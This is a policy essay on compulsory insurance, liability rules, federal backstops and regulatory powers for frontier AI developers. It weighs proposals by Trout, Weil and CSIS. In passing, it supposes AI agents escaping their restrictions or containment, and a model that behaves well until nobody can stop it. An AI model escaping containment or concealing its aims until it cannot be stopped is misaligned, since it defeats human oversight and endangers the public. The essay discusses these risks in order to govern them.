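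Insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law where states regulate them, but the exemption doesn't apply to boycotts. An insurer can decide on its own not to insure a careless developer. If several insurers agreed to refuse that developer every kind of insurance until it changed its practices, a court might treat their agreement as a boycott.

These rules allow a lot of monitoring. An inspector can usually warn all its clients about a security hole without revealing anybody's prices or launch dates, and two developers can each host evaluators without holding back any products. Joint delays carry the greatest legal risk, and rivalry also makes them the hardest to achieve. Bova and colleagues suggest that private regulators could enforce voluntary safety agreements between companies, but an agreement on when to release models would need careful legal design.

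A government could impose the delay itself, since a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Trout thinks an insurance requirement could also protect cooperation on safety from antitrust claims. That would depend on how lawmakers wrote the requirement. North Carolina left the regulation of dentistry to a board made up mostly of practising dentists, and the board tried to stop other businesses from whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board had no antitrust immunity because the state had not actively supervised it. A state that let developers run their own monitor would probably have to actively supervise the monitor's decisions for it to be immune.

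## Should insurance be compulsory for frontier developers?

Massachusetts made car owners carry liability insurance in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Contractors and nuclear operators must also show they can pay for the harm they might cause. Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would extend the requirement to frontier developers.

If insurance is voluntary, developers will probably buy too little. In the earlier example, a developer with $4 billion in assets preferred to stay uninsured because it could never pay for a $10 billion accident. A richer developer may be just as reluctant if its managers think the accident won't happen. Trout suspects that the company most willing to race ahead also most underestimates the danger, in which case it would be the least likely to want insurance despite needing it most.

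Requiring developers to buy insurance doesn't ensure that insurers will offer it. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would cover catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. Lawmakers who set a high limit would therefore also have to decide where the insurance will come from.

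### What the proposals would require

Trout describes both a good mandate and a bad one. The bad one applies to many developers and to businesses that use their models, covers mostly small and frequent harms, requires only about $100 million of cover and accepts captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure. Insurers would sell such policies and learn the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would use their captives, so no outsider would inspect them. Unless the law required insurers to be financially strong, weak ones could also win business by charging too little.

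His preferred mandate would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as chemical or biological attacks, failures of critical infrastructure and widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer could not be a captive and would need an A rating from AM Best, which grades insurers' ability to pay claims. Since nobody sells this cover, the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, it would set up a joint underwriting association, which makes ordinary insurers share a risk they would rather avoid. Premiums would be higher under the association, which gives developers a reason to form the mutual.

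Weil wants insurers to replace the verifiers that developers would choose and pay under current proposals. He would amend the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The government would set a minimum level of cover, which he does not specify, and check that insurers were solvent. Each policy would cover the whole company. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

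CSIS would keep insurance voluntary. Its paper recommends that governments license verifiers, collect data on AI incidents and prepare a federal backstop, a promise to pay for losses too large for the private market. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, funded the paper.

| Proposal | Who must buy | How much | From whom | Above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mandate Trout warns against | Many developers and business users | About $100 million | Any insurer, including a captive | The company's own assets |
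| Trout's preferred mandate | A few frontier developers | At least $2 billion, for named catastrophes | A mutual or joint underwriting association | The developer's own assets, perhaps up to a legal cap |
| Weil | Frontier developers | A minimum set by the government | Licensed insurers | Possibly other developers, then a public backstop |
| CSIS | Nobody | The buyer's choice | The open market | An industry pool, then the federal government |

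*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the AIUC-led study on silent cover, also surveys ways to pay for catastrophes. CSIS reads it as outlining an AI scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the study gives roughly those sums for the nuclear scheme and describes the proportions in its AI diagram as illustrative. The right size for an AI scheme is still an open question.

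### How much cover would change a decision?

The safety team from the earlier example gives a rough test of the $2 billion minimum. The team costs $12 million a year and halves a 0.4% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. With a $2 billion policy, it reduces expected claims by $4 million a year, a saving that a risk-based premium would pass on to the developer. The developer with $4 billion would still lose everything in an accident, so halving the chance of one is worth another $8 million a year to it. The total benefit of $12 million equals the cost of the team.

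Suppose a developer has $100 billion and its managers think an accident is ten times less likely than it is. They would value the premium discount in full but undervalue the protection of the company's own money.

| Policy limit | Team's yearly value to the developer with $4 billion | Team's yearly value as the richer developer's managers see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | $8 million | $2 million |
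| $2 billion | $12 million | $5.6 million |
| $3 billion | $14 million | $7.4 million |
| $6 billion | $20 million | $12.8 million |

The richer developer would need an insurance limit of about $5.6 billion before the price alone gave its managers enough reason to have the team. At a limit of $2 billion, the insurer would have to make the team a condition of cover.

These figures assume that the premium equals expected claims. At 6% to 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, compared with expected claims of $8 million. If the insurer halved that premium when the risk halved, the developer would save at least $60 million and hire the team at once. If most of the premium were a fixed charge for uncertainty, the saving would stay near $4 million. Weil expects developers to reduce the uncertainty charge by making their systems easier to evaluate,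 which is plausible for faults an insurer can test for.

A new mutual would also need capital. If five members each paid $160 million a year, they would need two and a half years to collect enough for one $2 billion claim. Until then, each member would have to promise to pay up to $400 million extra after an accident. If a shared flaw led to a $2 billion claim against every member, each would in effect pay its own claim.

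Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside investors, who earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues point out that these bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full sum in advance, and that they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would also want someone to assess the developers first.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

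Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices. Weil replies that they also began insuring satellite launches and nuclear reactors without a history of losses. By the 1970s, according to Trout, nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be much more accurate than a government report's estimate at the time of one in every 20,000 years.

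Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers' premiums will reward safety, though they accept that insurers may set them high enough to stay solvent. Assessing an AI company takes expertise that most insurers lack, so insurers will probably base premiums on revenue and industry, as they mostly do for cyber risks. Clients and brokers will also press for light inspections. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules imposed in advance are likely to substantially change how companies test and protect their AI systems.

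In their later article, Schwarcz and Wolff still expect insurance to work for some risks, such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to be counted. They also admit that regulators will struggle to decide which safeguards to require.

Trout replies that even a crude premium rises as a company grows, so it discourages reckless expansion. The effect would be tiny here, because a $160 million premium is about 0.24% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. His stronger reply is that an insurer that can't price a precaution can still require it, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. But the insurer has to know which precautions work, and Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on that for AI.

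Their argument weighs heavily against a broad mandate, which would recreate the cyber insurance market. By contrast, a sole insurer with five clients could afford to hire engineers, and no rival could win its clients by inspecting less. The nuclear insurance pool is the best precedent, but it offers only moderate support because reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think these worries are exaggerated. They expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did; cyber insurance is now a $16.5 billion a year business in the United States. Their forecast is a reason not to force companies to insure against ordinary chatbot errors, but it is less reassuring about catastrophes, because most cyber policies still exclude catastrophes or have low limits.

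The government could at least make insurers estimate their losses from an AI disaster in advance. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate their losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* reports that all but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and that at least 90% do. A similar exercise for AI would be cheap and might reveal which insurers could not survive a widespread model failure, though it would not measure how likely such a failure is.

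### When nobody can sue

Liability insurance pays only if the policyholder is legally responsible, so a mandate prevents little harm where courts would award no damages. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to write malicious software, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved. California's 2025 law adds little deterrence, because it caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

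*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. This liability would be strict, exclusive and capped. Exclusive liability means victims could sue only the developer, so suppliers and customers would not each need insurance for the same accident.

Trout cites workers' compensation as a precedent. American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also changed in those years, so insurers can't be credited with all of the improvement.

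The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that wider liability makes it substantially more expensive to compensate victims through insurance, a cost that supporters of strict liability may overlook. Confining strict liability to a short list of catastrophes would limit that cost.

Even with clear rules, $2 billion or $20 billion is far below the possible harm. For losses that exceed one company's means but not the industry's, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share. Suppose the developer with $4 billion and a $2 billion policy causes $20 billion of damage. Four rivals would split the remaining $14 billion, or $3.5 billion each. Developers would then have a strong reason to watch one another, but also a reason to drive out a poor newcomer, even a careful one, because they might have to pay for its accidents.

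He would also have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for near misses. Suppose an escaped agent does $20 million of damage, and such escapes lead to a $50 billion disaster once in 100 times. A punitive award of $500 million would make the developer pay for the risk it took while it still had the money. The Constitution limits such awards, and in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The Court has also let courts consider the harm that conduct could have caused, so a large award for a near miss might still be upheld. But California doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so an insurer there would have no money at stake in them.

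After the worst disasters, there might be no courts or victims left. Weil answers that the precautions against smaller accidents, such as better containment and security against theft, also protect against the largest ones. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, since it began with weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. His argument fails for a danger that causes no smaller accidents first, such as a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

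A government could charge developers for such dangers in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory public scheme whose fees depend on experts' estimates of each developer's risk. If the experts put the yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss at one in 100,000, the developer would pay $1 billion a year. At one in a million, it would pay $100 million. Since nobody could check the estimates against events, the scheme would use a scoring method designed to encourage honest answers by rewarding experts whose answers prove more common than the group had predicted.

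The fees would help pay for safety research under a matching formula that favours widely supported projects. In the formula's standard form, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get no matching funds. The fees could be useful even if they were set at badly wrong levels, as long as they fell when a developer took a worthwhile precaution.

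### Trusting a single insurer

A sole insurer could misjudge the risk or become too close to its clients. Trout relies partly on the A rating to stop developers from pressing the insurer to charge too little. But AM Best's rating would measure whether the insurer could pay claims, not whether it understood AI. No single developer would control a mutual's board, but three of five members that wanted faster releases could outvote the others. Independent directors would reduce that danger. The government could also keep testing models itself, since the earlier example suggested that a second monitor is worth its cost when a disaster could exceed $5 billion to $10 billion.

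The insurer might also lobby to weaken liability law instead of making its clients safer. Trout responds that victims' lawyers lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. But those reforms affected many industries, and a single insurer backed by a few of the world's richest companies might have more success.

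The harder choice is whether the insurer may refuse a developer. If cover is compulsory and only one insurer offers it, a refusal shuts the developer down, which gives a private body a lot of power. But an insurer that has to accept everyone loses its strongest threat. Weil thinks the system is working if a company's premium forces it to slow down. Trout warns that a lack of available insurance should not halt AI development. Both can be right, since a high price for dangerous conduct is different from a shortage of insurers. One compromise would let the insurer refuse but give the developer a quick appeal to a regulator.

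### What a federal backstop should pay for

The government already bears part of the risk without charging for it, because it would have to help the victims of a catastrophe and might rescue a company that much of the economy depended on. Trout and colleagues suggest that promising this help explicitly would let the government ask for something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or a share of premiums. The nuclear scheme has earned the government modest net revenue, but they call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard.

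CSIS also prefers the nuclear model, with federal money available only after private insurance and an industry pool have paid. It wants Congress to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Otherwise the courts will decide. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack until they settled in January 2024, because the insurers said the attack was an act of war.

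CSIS would collect incident data before settling the details. It also claims that an unused backstop would cost nothing. That ignores moral hazard, because a free guarantee can make companies less careful even in years when the government pays nothing. If private cover had a 0.1% chance each year of falling $50 billion short, a fair charge for the guarantee would be $50 million a year.

The size of the moral hazard depends on whom the government protects. A developer with $4 billion loses everything in a $10 billion accident whether or not the government compensates the victims the developer cannot pay. Compensating them would hardly affect how careful the developer is. Keeping the company in business would remove the loss its owners fear, as would capping liability at $10 billion for a developer with $100 billion. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little damage, because beyond some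 point more liability would not make anyone more careful.

### What only a government can do

An insurer gets its authority from its contract. It can demand records or suspend cover, but it can't search an office, question staff under oath or fine a company it doesn't insure. A legislature can give a regulator those powers, along with the power to stop a training run.

According to CSIS, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months and show it unredacted records. A federal official could have ordered extra audits after a serious incident. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation. A company that broke one rule throughout a 60-day training run would have faced at most $60 million in fines, and might have chosen to pay if it was racing its competitors.

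An insurance mandate could be combined with a power to stop training runs. The law could forbid frontier training without valid cover, much as Texas made a bond a condition of a driller's licence. If an insurer found that agents kept escaping their restrictions during training and suspended cover, it would have to tell the regulator within 72 hours, the time Illinois gives developers to report critical safety incidents. The regulator would then inspect and decide whether the run could continue. The insurer would supply the engineers and have a financial reason to notice the problem, while a public body that answers to the courts would decide what to do about it.

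The regulator would also need to act when the insurer saw no problem, because the insurer has no stake in losses above its coverage limit or in harm for which nobody can sue. The regulator could help the insurer as well. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores, which no private evaluator could produce, from classified tests of whether models can assist with weapons or cyberattacks.

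A duty to report to the regulator might make developers less open with their insurer. Aviation deals with a similar problem by removing names from reports of near misses and giving the people who file them some protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of these reports a year. CSIS proposes the same approach for minor AI incidents and compulsory reporting for severe ones.

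An insurance mandate could still give politicians an excuse to do nothing else. Schwarcz and Wolff cite the precedent of cybersecurity, where the American government turned to insurers in 2012 but Congress took until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other, because the threat of regulation keeps private inspectors strict and insurers can try out safeguards that governments later require. He also accepts in his 2024 work that insurance is no substitute for regulation.

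Both sides of the dispute over compulsory insurance want more reporting of AI incidents, and CSIS would start there. Reporting duties would help regulators even if no insurer ever offered $2 billion of cover, so these duties need not wait until the dispute is settled. An insurance mandate is harder to introduce early because it requires an insurer able to pay claims and a law defining when it must pay.
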